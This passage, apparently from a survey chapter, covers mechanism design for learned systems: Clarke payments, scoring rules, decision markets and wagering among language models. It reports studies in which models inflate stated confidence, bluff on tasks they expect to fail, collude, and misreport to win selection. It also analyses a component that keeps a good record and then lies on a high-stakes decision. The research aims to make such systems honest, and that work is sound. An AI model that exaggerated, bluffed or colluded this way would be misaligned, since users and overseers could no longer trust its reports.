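Clarke payments deter a component from exaggerating alone, but they don't always deter components from exaggerating together. Suppose B and C both report (0, 0, 20). Either report alone would make z win, so neither component changes the outcome and neither pays anything. B gets 8 instead of 7, C gets 9 instead of 7, and A gets nothing. Neither B nor C can gain by changing only its own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium, like the bids of 100 and 0.

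Learning systems may come to collude without any agreement. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, language models that set prices for sellers arrive at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Q-learning algorithms had already done the same. Components that repeatedly bid against one another might similarly learn to keep the price of acting low. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

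A component that can add copies of itself doesn't need a partner to avoid paying. If A takes part twice and each copy reports (20, 0, 0), x wins with a total of 42. If either copy were removed, x would still win by 22 to 17, so neither copy pays, and A gets x for free instead of paying 15.

The duplicates in Chang's design can also profit by colluding. Suppose two copies value winning at 0.8 and the best rival bids 0.6. If both copies bid honestly, the winner pays 0.8 and makes no profit. If one copy bids 0 instead, the other wins for 0.6 and keeps 0.2. A training method that rewarded the pair for their joint profit would encourage this and remove the competition the duplicates were meant to provide.

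### Where the payments go

Clarke payments are not budget balanced, meaning that the total the components pay does not equal the total they receive. In the running example, A pays 3 and nobody receives it. Returning the money to the others would give them a new reason to exaggerate. Suppose B and C each receive half of A's payment. If B reports (0, 7, 10) instead of (0, 7, 8), y still wins, but A's payment rises from 3 to 5, and B's share rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

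For a single decision in a learned system, the designer can easily solve this problem by subtracting the 3 from A's reward and giving it to nobody. The problem is harder when components sell states to one another, because earlier components also learn from the payments how useful their actions were. Paying a seller more than the buyer spends caused the bubbles in the Chain environment, while passing on too little caused the collapse in the translation market.

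### Components that respond to the charge

A charge works only if it affects how the component reports. Charging a frozen language model changes nothing unless some other part of the system responds, such as the trained bidding networks in the study by Gemp and colleagues. A component trained only to predict returns would respond in the wrong way. If A's Q-learning module treated the charge as ordinary reward, its value for y would fall from 6 to 3, and the total for y would fall from 20 to 17, level with z. The charge should instead train the part of A that chooses the report, leaving the Q-values as estimates of what the action itself is worth.

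The charges also don't determine how much each component should count. If the designer multiplies A's rewards by 4, A's honest report makes x win, and A pays 15 and keeps 25. The larger rewards in effect give A more to spend, so somebody still has to decide how much influence each component starts with, as with a vote budget.

Language models may not have a fixed set of values to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that the same model can rank the options differently under different prompts, and proves that for some prompts, misreporting then beats honesty under any Clarke-type payment. This is consistent with the original guarantee, which assumes that each participant's values stay the same. A designer can satisfy that assumption by training the model on one fixed reward, but a prompt alone may not be enough.

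Even a component with fixed values can sincerely misjudge what an action is worth. *MarketBench* (2026) notes that markets for AI agents work when the agents can accurately price their own costs and limitations. If A sincerely believes that x is worth 30 to it, its honest report of (30, 6, 0) makes x win. A pays 15 but receives only 10, so it loses 5. The charge depends only on the reports, so it is the same whether x turns out well or badly. A will repeat the mistake unless it also learns from the outcome.

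## The view that components should be judged by results

Proponents of this view want the system to act on a component's recommendations and compare the results with what the component predicted. The system would then give less influence to components whose recommendations turn out worse than predicted.

Regression also compares reports with results, but it uses the difference to correct the component's estimates. Judging a component by results uses the difference to set its reward or influence, so this approach might also work on a component that chooses what to report.

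### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule scores a forecast after the event, using a formula that gives the honest forecast the highest expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It equals twice the probability forecast for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. The table shows the scores for a component that believes an action has a 70% chance of success.

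| Reported chance | Score after success | Score after failure | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Reporting 90% gains a little if the action succeeds but loses much more if it fails. In general, reporting p instead of the true belief q lowers the expected score by 2(p − q)². A flat fee of $5 is also proper, since lying doesn't increase it, but it gives no reason to be honest. Under a strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic score, only the honest forecast maximizes the expected score.

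### When the forecasts choose the action

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. But when a system uses forecasts to choose an action, the forecasts determine which result the system observes, and the guarantee of honesty can fail.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a decision market, a scheme that Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each available action, and the decision maker uses the final forecasts to choose one. Each expert then earns the score of its own forecast for the chosen action minus the score of the previous forecast for that action.

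Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind. The expert hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so it earns nothing. If the expert reports honestly on solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an expected 2 × (1/3)², or 2/9, for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5, and it never tests the false forecast for wind.

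Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first described this problem in 2010, for a single expert. They showed that if the forecasts determine the action without randomness, no scoring rule can make honesty the expert's only best policy.

B can exploit the same gap in the running example by reporting (0, 0, 8). The system picks z, which is worth exactly what B reported, and never tests B's false value for y.

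Omissions are also hard to detect. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) considers a choice between keeping old software and deploying an update. A forecast that combines minor and major failures into one outcome can lead to the wrong choice, and the decision maker can't tell whether the forecast left out something important about the rejected option.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an expert may also favour actions whose results are easy to predict. Suppose action a succeeds 60% of the time and action b only 1% of the time. An accurate forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.52 if the system takes a, and 0.98 if it takes b. The expert therefore scores best by reporting the true 1% for b and claiming that a has no chance of success, so that the system takes b.

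### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by giving every action some chance of selection and dividing the score by that chance. Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. If the expert is honest, the company chooses solar only 10% of the time, but the score then counts ten times as much. Correcting the forecast for solar therefore still adds 2/9 to the expert's score on average. Claiming that wind has no chance lowers the expert's expected score by 2 × (2/5)², or 0.32, however rarely the company chooses wind, which takes it from 0.22 to −0.10.

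Every scoring rule for a decision market needs this element of chance. If the system never takes some action, two experts who disagree only about that action would expect the same score as each other from any given report, so the rule can't make each of them prefer its own honest report.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives extra weight to the questions least likely to be marked.

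The decision maker can take the most promising action with a probability arbitrarily close to 1, but it must sometimes take others, including the worst. Lower probabilities also make the scores more erratic, which makes it harder for a component to learn from them. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance, its score must be multiplied by 1,000 when the system takes it.

### What trained forecasters did

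In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) trained simulated forecasters with and without random choices. The system had to pick one of two urns. Two thirds of the balls in a good urn were red, compared with one third in a bad urn. Each forecaster saw one or more balls and revised the forecasts for both urns. Training adjusted each forecaster's reports to raise its score.

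The randomised system picked the urn with the better forecast 90% of the time. With 3, 5, 9 or 15 forecasters that each saw one ball, the final forecasts became very accurate. The system did as well as one with a single forecaster that saw all the balls. It did worse than an ideal observer because it was designed to pick the urn with the worse forecast 10% of the time.

When the system always took the more promising urn, a single forecaster still learned to report honestly in most runs, although it could have scored higher by misreporting. In some runs, it learned to underreport for the urn it knew less about. After seeing a red ball from the first urn, it gave an accurate forecast for that urn but lowered its forecast for the second, about which it had learned nothing. This made the system more likely to pick the first urn, where the forecaster could earn a score for its information.

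Wang and Pfeiffer found no such underreporting after a blue ball, although it could also have raised the forecaster's score. A blue ball makes the first urn look worse, so the forecaster would have to lower its forecast for the second urn much further to change the choice. A smaller reduction only lowers the score, so training in small steps is unlikely to reach the larger one.

When three forecasters reported in turn, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns, and the others corrected it. The final forecasts were accurate and the system chose about as well as under the randomised rule, but the first forecaster earned much more than the others. Its overstatement makes some sense, because its forecast for an urn counted only if the system picked that urn. The system tended to pick an urn when the later forecasters had seen favourable evidence, so a picked urn was more likely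 to be good than the first forecaster's own ball suggested.

Each forecaster had only twelve adjustable weights, so the experiment shows that training for a score can produce strategic misreports even in very simple learners. It doesn't show how often larger models would learn them.

### Paying for a recommendation

A system that asks a single expert which action to take doesn't need to choose at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, knowing that the system will follow the recommendation. They prove that a scoring rule can safely reward only information about the result's expected value to the system. A bonus for correctly predicting how much the result might vary, for example, could make the expert recommend an action simply because its result is predictable.

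The rules that work amount to selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose each share pays the total true value of the chosen action, and the share price rises steadily, so that the tenth share costs 10 and the twentieth costs 20. An expert who knows the values in the running example will recommend y, which has a total value of 20, and buy 20 shares. These pay 400 and cost about 200, for a profit of 200. Recommending z and buying 17 shares would earn only about 145. If the expert recommended y but claimed its value was 30, it would have to buy 30 shares, and its profit would fall to 150.

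Shares can also outweigh an expert's own interest in the decision. If A made the recommendation, it would get 10 from x and 6 from y, but its profit on the shares would be 72 with x and 200 with y. A would still do better to recommend y if the designer cut the share payments to a thirtieth. In effect, the shares tie A's reward to the total, as difference rewards do, so the designer must be able to measure the total.

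Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when several experts advise a project, nobody should be able to bet against it. An expert who would profit from a bad result would have a reason to give bad advice.

### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns which advice to trust. The agent can't work out every consequence of its choices. For example, it might have to bet on a digit of π that would take too long to compute.

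The advice comes from hypotheses, which can be any programs the agent is willing to consider. In each round t, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward hₜ between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an action, gives its own estimate eₜ of the reward, and then receives the actual reward rₜ. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round when hₜ exceeds eₜ. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended action, and the hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over all its tests.

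A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two requirements:

- It must not overestimate. The average of eₜ − rₜ must not remain above any positive number as the rounds go on.
- It must cover every hypothesis. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record at those rejections must fall without limit.

Either requirement is easy to meet on its own. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. Together, the requirements prevent the agent from ignoring good recommendations. Suppose one hypothesis always predicts a reward of 0.6 and recommends an action that yields at least that much. Its record can't fall below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6, and to avoid overestimating, its average reward must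 be at least 0.6 too.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance in each round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so a hypothesis with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

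Suppose a reliable hypothesis promises 0.6 for an action worth 0.6, while an exaggerating one promises 1 for an action worth 0.2. Both start with no wealth and receive an allowance of 1/t before round t. The exaggerating hypothesis bids all its wealth, and the reliable one always has enough wealth to bid 0.6.

| Round | Boastful hypothesis's bid | Reliable hypothesis's bid | The agent follows | Reward |
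|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Boastful | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Boastful | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Reliable | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Boastful | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Reliable | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.60 | Reliable | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.60 | Boastful | 0.2 |

After each win, the boastful hypothesis has only 0.2 left and needs more than 0.4 in allowances before it can win again, which takes longer each time. Its next wins come in rounds 11, 17, 26, 40, 60 and 90, for a total of ten tests in the first 100 rounds. By then, its record is −8, and the agent has earned 56 instead of the 60 it could have earned from the reliable hypothesis. The agent's estimates have been too high by an average of 0.05.

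A hypothesis can't win here by understating the value of a rival action, because it reports a value only for the action it recommends. But the agent can find the compromise y only if some hypothesis recommends it. The guarantees also apply only in the long run and don't limit how much the agent loses before then.

### An arbiter that ignores the size of the reports

Simpkins and Isbell apply the idea of learning from results to whole modules. Their arbiter, Arbi-Q, learns how well the rabbit does in each situation when it follows FindFood and when it follows AvoidWolf. The selected module makes its preferred move, and both modules learn from the result. The arbiter has its own reward, which is 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when it meets the wolf and 0.5 on every other step.

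Arbi-Q and the system that added Q-values initially reached similar scores. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by 10 lowered the score of the system that added Q-values but did not affect Arbi-Q. In each situation, AvoidWolf's highest-valued move stays the same, so the arbiter receives the same proposals. Arbi-Q also performed equally well whether its modules learned by Sarsa or by Q-learning, unlike the system that added Q-values.

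The drawback is that somebody has to write a reward for the arbiter that captures the goal of the whole system. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to do this, and suggest thinking of the reward as the score in a video game. In their experiment, the arbiter's reward was identical to the score they used to compare the two systems. This gave Arbi-Q an advantage, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the tenfold change didn't harm Arbi-Q.

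An arbiter may also need to see the whole state, which reduces the benefit of using modules. For the rabbit, the arbiter would have to learn 31,250 values, one for each module in each of the 15,625 situations. A single learner with four possible moves would need 62,500.

The experiment tested a change of units rather than strategic reports. A module that could choose its proposals would still have a reason to misreport, but the misreport might help the system. In the running example, suppose the arbiter's reward is the total true value. If A proposes x while B and C propose z, the arbiter learns to follow B or C, and A gets nothing. If A proposes y instead, the arbiter learns to follow A, because y has a higher total value than z. A then gets 6, and the system reaches the compromise.

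### Weights that depend on past performance

A simpler approach gives each component a single weight and adjusts it based on the component's record. Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia (2017), in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, study this for voting, where voters gain weight if they supported good choices. They want the system's average regret, measured against the best single voter, to approach zero.

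They show that this is possible for any voting rule if the weights can be randomised. With n voters and T rounds, total regret then grows no faster than √(T ln n), or √(Tn ln n) if the system sees only the result of the option it chose. But if neither the weights nor the voting rule is randomised, no reasonable rule can guarantee that average regret approaches zero. One difficulty is that a tiny change in the weights can switch the winner from the best option to the worst. Some randomised rules, including the Borda lottery, work even when the weights aren't randomised.

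These results measure the system against the votes it receives, whether or not they are honest. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who choose their forecasts to gain weight. What they report depends on how the system measures errors. Suppose it uses the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes that the chance is 49% expects an error of 0.4998 from an honest forecast but only 0.49 from a forecast of 0, so it will report 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, the average forecast will be 50%, although the average of their beliefs is about 75%.

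Squared error removes this incentive because the honest forecast has the lowest expected squared error. But a designer may have reasons to care about absolute error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under absolute error, no natural method can make average regret approach zero when experts seek weight. Their best method that gives experts reason to report honestly can have up to 2.62 times the loss of the best expert in the long run. If experts would report honestly anyway, the standard randomised method nearly matches the best expert.

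*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) points out that experts usually care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight doesn't change anyone's influence. Even squared error then leaves a small incentive to misreport. Suppose two of three equally weighted experts report that an event has no chance, and the third believes the chance is 50%. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the third expert keeps gives it a larger share. The third expert therefore does slightly better by reporting more than 50%. With a standard update and a learning rate of 0.5, its best report is about 53%.

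Freeman and colleagues correct this by comparing each expert's loss with the average loss:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

where η sets how fast the shares change. An expert's expected share now falls in a straight line as its own expected loss rises, so the honest report maximises it. Total regret is at most 2√(T ln K) with K experts, if losses lie between 0 and 1. For three experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 210, or 0.021 per round. On forecasts from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, the method's regret was almost identical to that of the standard method.

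This honesty guarantee covers experts who care only about their influence in the next round. For experts who plan further ahead, Freeman and colleagues identify another method that keeps reports honest, but the evidence that its average regret shrinks comes only from simulations. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies how to keep experts honest when the system selects several of them in each round.

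### Wagers among language models

A component may be more accurate on some questions than others, and a single weight can't reflect that. Asking language models how confident they are is risky because a model may overstate its confidence to be selected, as Zhou and colleagues found. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) instead have each model wager on its own prediction, and they use the wagers as weights in the combined prediction.

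A model with wager w earns

w × (own score − baseline − cw)

where the score comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, the baseline depends only on the other models' predictions and wagers, and c is a positive constant. For any positive wager, the model's own prediction affects only its own score, so the honest prediction is best whatever the other models do.

The last term discourages oversized wagers. If a model predicts that it will beat the baseline by d, its best wager is d/(2c). For example, if c is 0.5 and the model predicts a score of 0.8 against a baseline of 0.6, its best wager is 0.2, which earns an expected 0.02. Wagering 0.6 to gain influence would lose an expected 0.06. A model that predicts a score below the baseline should wager nothing. Under an earlier wagering scheme, a model did best to wager either nothing or as much as possible, so its wager gave little information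 about the size of the advantage it predicted.

Luo and colleagues trained a small network for each language model to choose the model's wager from its internal activity. They tested groups of different models and groups in which each model had private information. On four sets of questions and one forecasting test, the combined predictions were as accurate as those of methods that train the weights centrally, and the models did not have to share their private information.

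The proof that the models will report honestly assumes that each one maximizes only its earnings from the wagers. A model that also benefits when the system adopts a particular answer might accept a loss on its wager to make that answer more likely. The designer may also have to cover a limited deficit, because the models' payments don't always balance.

### Mistakes that the system cannot afford

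A system can test promises while losing little value. In the running example, a system that picks y 90% of the time and x and z 5% of the time each gets an average total value of 19.45 instead of 20. But suppose a fourth action would cause a loss of 10,000. Taking it once in 1,000 decisions would lower the average total value by about 10 per decision, half the value of y. The designer could lower its chance to one in a million, but would then have to count its score a million times in the rare cases when the system took it.

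Some mistakes also prevent further learning. The arbiter could learn from fatal errors because the simulated rabbit reappeared somewhere else after the wolf ate it, but a physical robot might not get a second chance. The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe has a further weakness, because it judges each choice by its immediate reward. A hypothesis can therefore keep a good record while recommending an action that yields the high reward it predicted but leads to disaster in the next round.

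A designer can remove dangerous actions before the components report, or test actions in a simulation. Both require the designer to know something about the dangers without trying the actions. Selling shares to a single expert avoids random tests, but the system still learns from the result only after following the advice.

### Accuracy until a decision matters

A component could also build a good record on unimportant decisions and then lie about an important one. Methods that change weights gradually do little to deter this. With three experts and 10,000 rounds, the η that Freeman and colleagues use is about 0.01, so a single false report, however extreme, lowers a component's share by only about 1%. Low average regret doesn't rule out such lies, because the bound of 210 limits the total loss but not when it occurs. The losses could all fall on the most important decisions.

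Such a component has to recognise when a lie will benefit it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result. An agent that meets their requirements must use more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choices and promise a reward of 1 in every round while recommending an action that the agent was about to reject. The agent would never test the promise, so the hypothesis's record would never get worse.

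One remedy is to compensate a component for what it gives up by being honest. Boutilier proposed this in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), for experts who care which action the decision maker takes. If A received an extra 4 whenever the system chose y and 10 whenever it chose z, it would get 10 in every case and have no reason to distort a forecast. But to set these amounts, the designer would need to know A's true values, which A might misreport.

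Larger rewards for accuracy can also outweigh a component's interest in the decision. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proves that honest advice remains the best policy if

γ > D + 2Lε

where γ is the expected payment a component gives up by misreporting and D is the most it can gain from changing the decision. The last term covers a component's influence over its own assessment. L measures how much the assessment can change the payment, and ε measures how far the component's report can influence the assessment.

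In the table of quadratic scores, reporting 90% instead of 70% lowers A's expected score by 0.08. If the misreport would gain 4 for A by making the system choose x instead of y, the designer would have to multiply the scores by more than 50 to deter it. This works only if A can't influence its own assessment, since multiplying the scores multiplies L as well as γ. For a quadratic score with two outcomes, L is 2 before scaling, so the condition fails at any scale if A's report can shift the probability of a favourable assessment by 2 percentage points or more. This might happen if a language model judges whether an action succeeded and A's report biases its judgement towards success. Della Penna's solution lets the report influence the decision but bases the assessment on evidence the component didn't supply, such as hidden tests or later audits.

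## Do trained components exaggerate in practice?

People who rely on prediction training expect components to report roughly what they have learned, while those who propose restrictive rules or charges expect them to exaggerate whenever it raises their reward. The experiments partly support both views, because the components arrived at their reports in different ways. Some learned to match their reports to outcomes, and some learned by reinforcement on their own rewards. Others gained or lost influence according to how useful they were. The language models in the most recent studies were only told how their reports would affect their rewards.

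### Reports fitted to outcomes

Researchers have often found inflated values in components trained by prediction, but the causes were noisy estimates and the illusion of control, not strategic exaggeration. Both errors would occur even if nobody used the numbers to make a decision.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that language models have no motive to exaggerate. They study how to combine several models' answers to multiple-choice questions when the correct answers are unknown. The "surprisingly popular" rule, a method developed for human crowds, picks the answer given more often than one would predict from the group's answers. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this rule favours the correct answer less strongly on average than a majority vote does. They comment that the rule was designed for settings with incentives, whereas language models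 "have no incentive to deliberately provide incorrect answers".

If that is true, combining the answers is purely a statistical problem. Suppose there are K possible answers and a model is right with probability x. If the models' errors are independent, the best rule gives that model's vote a weight of

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better model outweighs five of the weaker ones but not six. Since the true accuracies are unknown, Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the models agree. Weighting four strong models this way raised accuracy on a broad set of exam questions from 89.3% under majority voting to 90.4%. On the harder questions, where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%.

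These results do not test the claim about incentives, because the models gained nothing when the system adopted their answers. The claim is plausible under those conditions, but it could fail if further training rewarded a model for its weight. In one version of the method, the system estimates a model's accuracy by how often its answer matches the combined answer. A model trained to gain weight would then be rewarded for giving the answer the others were likely to give, even if its own evidence supported a different one.

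### Learning from the component's own reward

Components trained on their own rewards have learned to misreport in several small experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman's voters put all their voting power behind one action, and some of Wang and Pfeiffer's forecasters underreported the option they knew less about. Chang's bidders sometimes learned bids far from their true values. In each case, the payment or voting rule let components gain by misreporting, or at least gave them no reason to report accurately.

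A truthful rule removes that gain, but it helps only if the components learn to report honestly. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study this for peer prediction, a family of methods that reward unverifiable reports based on how they compare with other people's reports. Two learners, Alice and Bob, each see a yes-or-no signal about every task. Alice earns a point if her report matches Bob's on the same task, and loses a point if it matches Bob's report on the previous task. Bob is scored the same way.

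Suppose Alice and Bob both see "yes" on 40% of tasks, both see "no" on 40%, and see different signals on the rest. If both are honest, Alice matches Bob 80% of the time on the same task and 50% of the time on the previous one, so she earns 0.3 per task on average. If she always says "yes", she matches his current and previous reports equally often and earns nothing. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But if both reverse every signal, their reports still match 80% of the time, and each still earns 0.3.

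Many learning methods guarantee no regret, which here means that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned more on average. Feng and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not ensure honesty under any payment rule based on a fixed number of recent reports. Alice and Bob could ignore their signals and follow a prearranged sequence of reports, chosen so that neither would have earned more with any fixed strategy.

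The result is better for learners that choose between strategies according to what each would have earned so far. Two such learners end up either both honest or both reversing their signals. If Bob is usually honest, Alice earns more by being honest, so she becomes more likely to be honest, which in turn rewards Bob's honesty. If one is honest while the other reverses, each loses 0.3 per task on average until one of them switches.

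The proof requires that, as one strategy pulls ahead, the chance of choosing any other falls quickly enough. The original 2022 version left out this condition. Without it, the learners may become honest almost all the time but never stop making occasional exceptions. The softmax formula satisfies the condition because the chance of choosing a worse strategy falls exponentially as the lead grows.

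This is encouraging for designers of truthful rules, but the learners had an easy task. They chose among only four strategies (honesty, reversal, always "yes" and always "no") and received feedback on what each would have earned. A component trained by reinforcement usually receives only the reward for the report it sent, and it can misstate a number in many more ways. The designer also needs outside information to tell honesty from reversal. The simulations in the paper add little support, because the code drew signals from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions. It also counted runs in which both learners ignored their signals as having converged.

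### Units rewarded for influence

In *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung (2020) built neural networks out of components that seek influence for its own sake. The networks learned well, even though such components might seem especially likely to exaggerate.

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, calculates how each connection affects the final result. A simpler method, REINFORCE, can give every unit the same reward, which creates the signal-to-noise problem described earlier. Chung instead treats each hidden unit (one whose output goes to other units rather than directly to the environment) as a separate learner with its own reward. A hidden unit's outgoing weights determine how strongly later units respond to it, and the unit is rewarded for making these weights larger, whether positive or negative. Only the final unit learns from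 the task reward.

The table gives the average scores over all training episodes. Higher scores are better, and Acrobot's are always negative.

| Task | Units seeking influence | Units sharing one reward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer (selecting the right input) | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 390 | 164 | 412 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −134 | −92 |
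| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 111 | −94 | 72 |

Seeking influence helped the network because a unit could not set its own outgoing weights. Those weights grew only if the unit's output helped later units earn reward, and a unit that sent random noise would end up with weights near zero. The units also could not exaggerate, because each could send only 0 or 1, but under the sum rule a component gains influence directly by sending a larger number. Chung's result therefore supports rewarding components for influence only when another learner sets that influence based on results, as the rabbit's arbiter does.

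Even then, the units' objectives match the network's only approximately. Chung proves that the mismatch can grow with the square of a unit's outgoing weights, so it is worst for the most influential units. In a simplified case, let u be a unit's output multiplied by its outgoing weight, and suppose the network's performance is u − u²/2, which is highest when u is 1. The unit's reward is proportional to its weight times the rate at which performance improves as the weight grows, which works out as u − u². This reward is highest when u is 0.5 and is zero when u is 1, because the weight has stopped growing there. The two objectives almost coincide when u is small, so Chung recommends a penalty on large weights. A small penalty improved performance on the multiplexer task.

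Selecting for influence is an older idea. From the 1960s onwards, several researchers replaced units that had small outgoing weights with new, random ones. This also favoured units that were useful to other units. We can't infer from this work what would happen if a designer kept the modules that most often won under the sum rule.

### Language models that know how they will be paid

The strongest evidence of exaggeration that looks deliberate comes from language models. Zhou and colleagues gave groups of six models 200 questions that required searching the web. A coordinator could use only two of the six contributions and chose those with the highest stated confidence.

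With each model's answer and initial confidence held fixed, rewarding models only for being selected raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218, the increase mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Of the models whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% reported confidence above the cutoff when rewarded, and none did without the reward.

Adding a proper scoring rule on a matching scale cut the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of those models still crossed the cutoff. The score was too weak to offset the reward for being selected. A model that needed to overstate by 0.3 to be selected would gain 1 from selection and lose only 0.09 from the score.

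The unaided models exaggerated less often than these payoffs would justify. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues showed them the other models' reports and a table of the expected payoff for each report they could send. The table did not mark the best choice, and the models still chose what to report. Under the same scoring scheme, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. The extra information may have helped them recognize that exaggerating would raise their expected payoff, which suggests that models sometimes don't exaggerate because they fail to work out their incentives.

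In Arghal and colleagues' delegation game, one model bluffed on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and claimed high confidence on 98% of those it would probably complete. If the two kinds of task were equally common, more than a third of its confident reports would be about tasks it expected to fail. Where the theory predicted that it should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time. It usually chose the report that was best given its stated expectations, but it underestimated how readily the user would trust it.

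The effect also appeared when the model had to judge its own chances. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it was right 72.6% of the time but reported an average confidence of 82.2% when asked directly. The incentive to win tasks doubled this gap, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Its confidence also became less informative, as the difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points.

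Arghal and colleagues applied the model's behaviour in the simpler game to a simulated user. They calculate that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of the benefit of working with an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would suffer about 71% of that loss, because a confident report no longer distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones.

Misreporting does not always benefit models. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines rules that match participants with one another based on the rankings they submit. Under the Boston mechanism, which favours those who rank an option first, models with full information about the others' preferences appeared to manipulate the result on purpose. Under a more complicated rule that is also open to manipulation, their misreports often left them worse off. This exploratory analysis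 suggests that models can try to exploit a rule even when they find it hard to do so successfully.

In all these experiments, the models were told about the incentive rather than trained on it. A model may treat a stated payoff as an instruction to maximise it, as if playing a role in a game. The results show that current models can exaggerate, and often do, when told that exaggerating increases their payoff. They do not show that a model would learn to exaggerate from rewards alone, or would exaggerate if nobody mentioned a payoff.

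### Audited pivot scoring

Zhou and colleagues also propose a remedy, audited pivot scoring, which combines several of the payments described earlier. A component still receives its benefit from selection, and the system then adds

(audit weight) × (value of its place × outcome + η × score) − selection benefit − Clarke charge

The outcome is 1 if the component's answer was useful and 0 otherwise. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, and η sets how much it counts. Checking every answer would take a lot of work, so the system audits each one with a fixed probability, including those it did not select. The audit weight is 1 divided by that probability if the answer is audited and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average reward the same as if every answer were audited.

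Suppose two components compete for one place, worth 1 to the system. The first estimates that its answer has a 40% chance of being useful, while the second reports 50%. Being selected also brings the first component a private benefit of 1, and it could win the place by reporting 51%.

With a scoring rule alone, this gains the component 1 and loses it 0.11², or about 0.01. Boutilier's remedy of compensating experts for their interest in the decision cancels the gain of 1, leaving a loss of about 0.01. Audited pivot scoring adds a Clarke charge of 0.5 and an expected payment of 0.4 for a useful answer, so the component loses another 0.1, or about 0.11 in total.

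The larger loss matters when the designer misjudges how much a component benefits from being selected. If the true benefit were 1.05, the uncancelled 0.05 would make the lie worthwhile under Boutilier's scheme but not under audited pivot scoring. If the rival had reported 41%, however, a component reporting 42% would have lost only about 0.01 under audited pivot scoring and 0.0004 under Boutilier's scheme. Even a small uncancelled benefit can make lying worthwhile for components close to a sharp cutoff.

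The next table gives the results for the language models. The average gap is the average distance between a model's final report and its initial confidence, in either direction.

| Payment scheme | Payoff table shown? | Average gap | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection and score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
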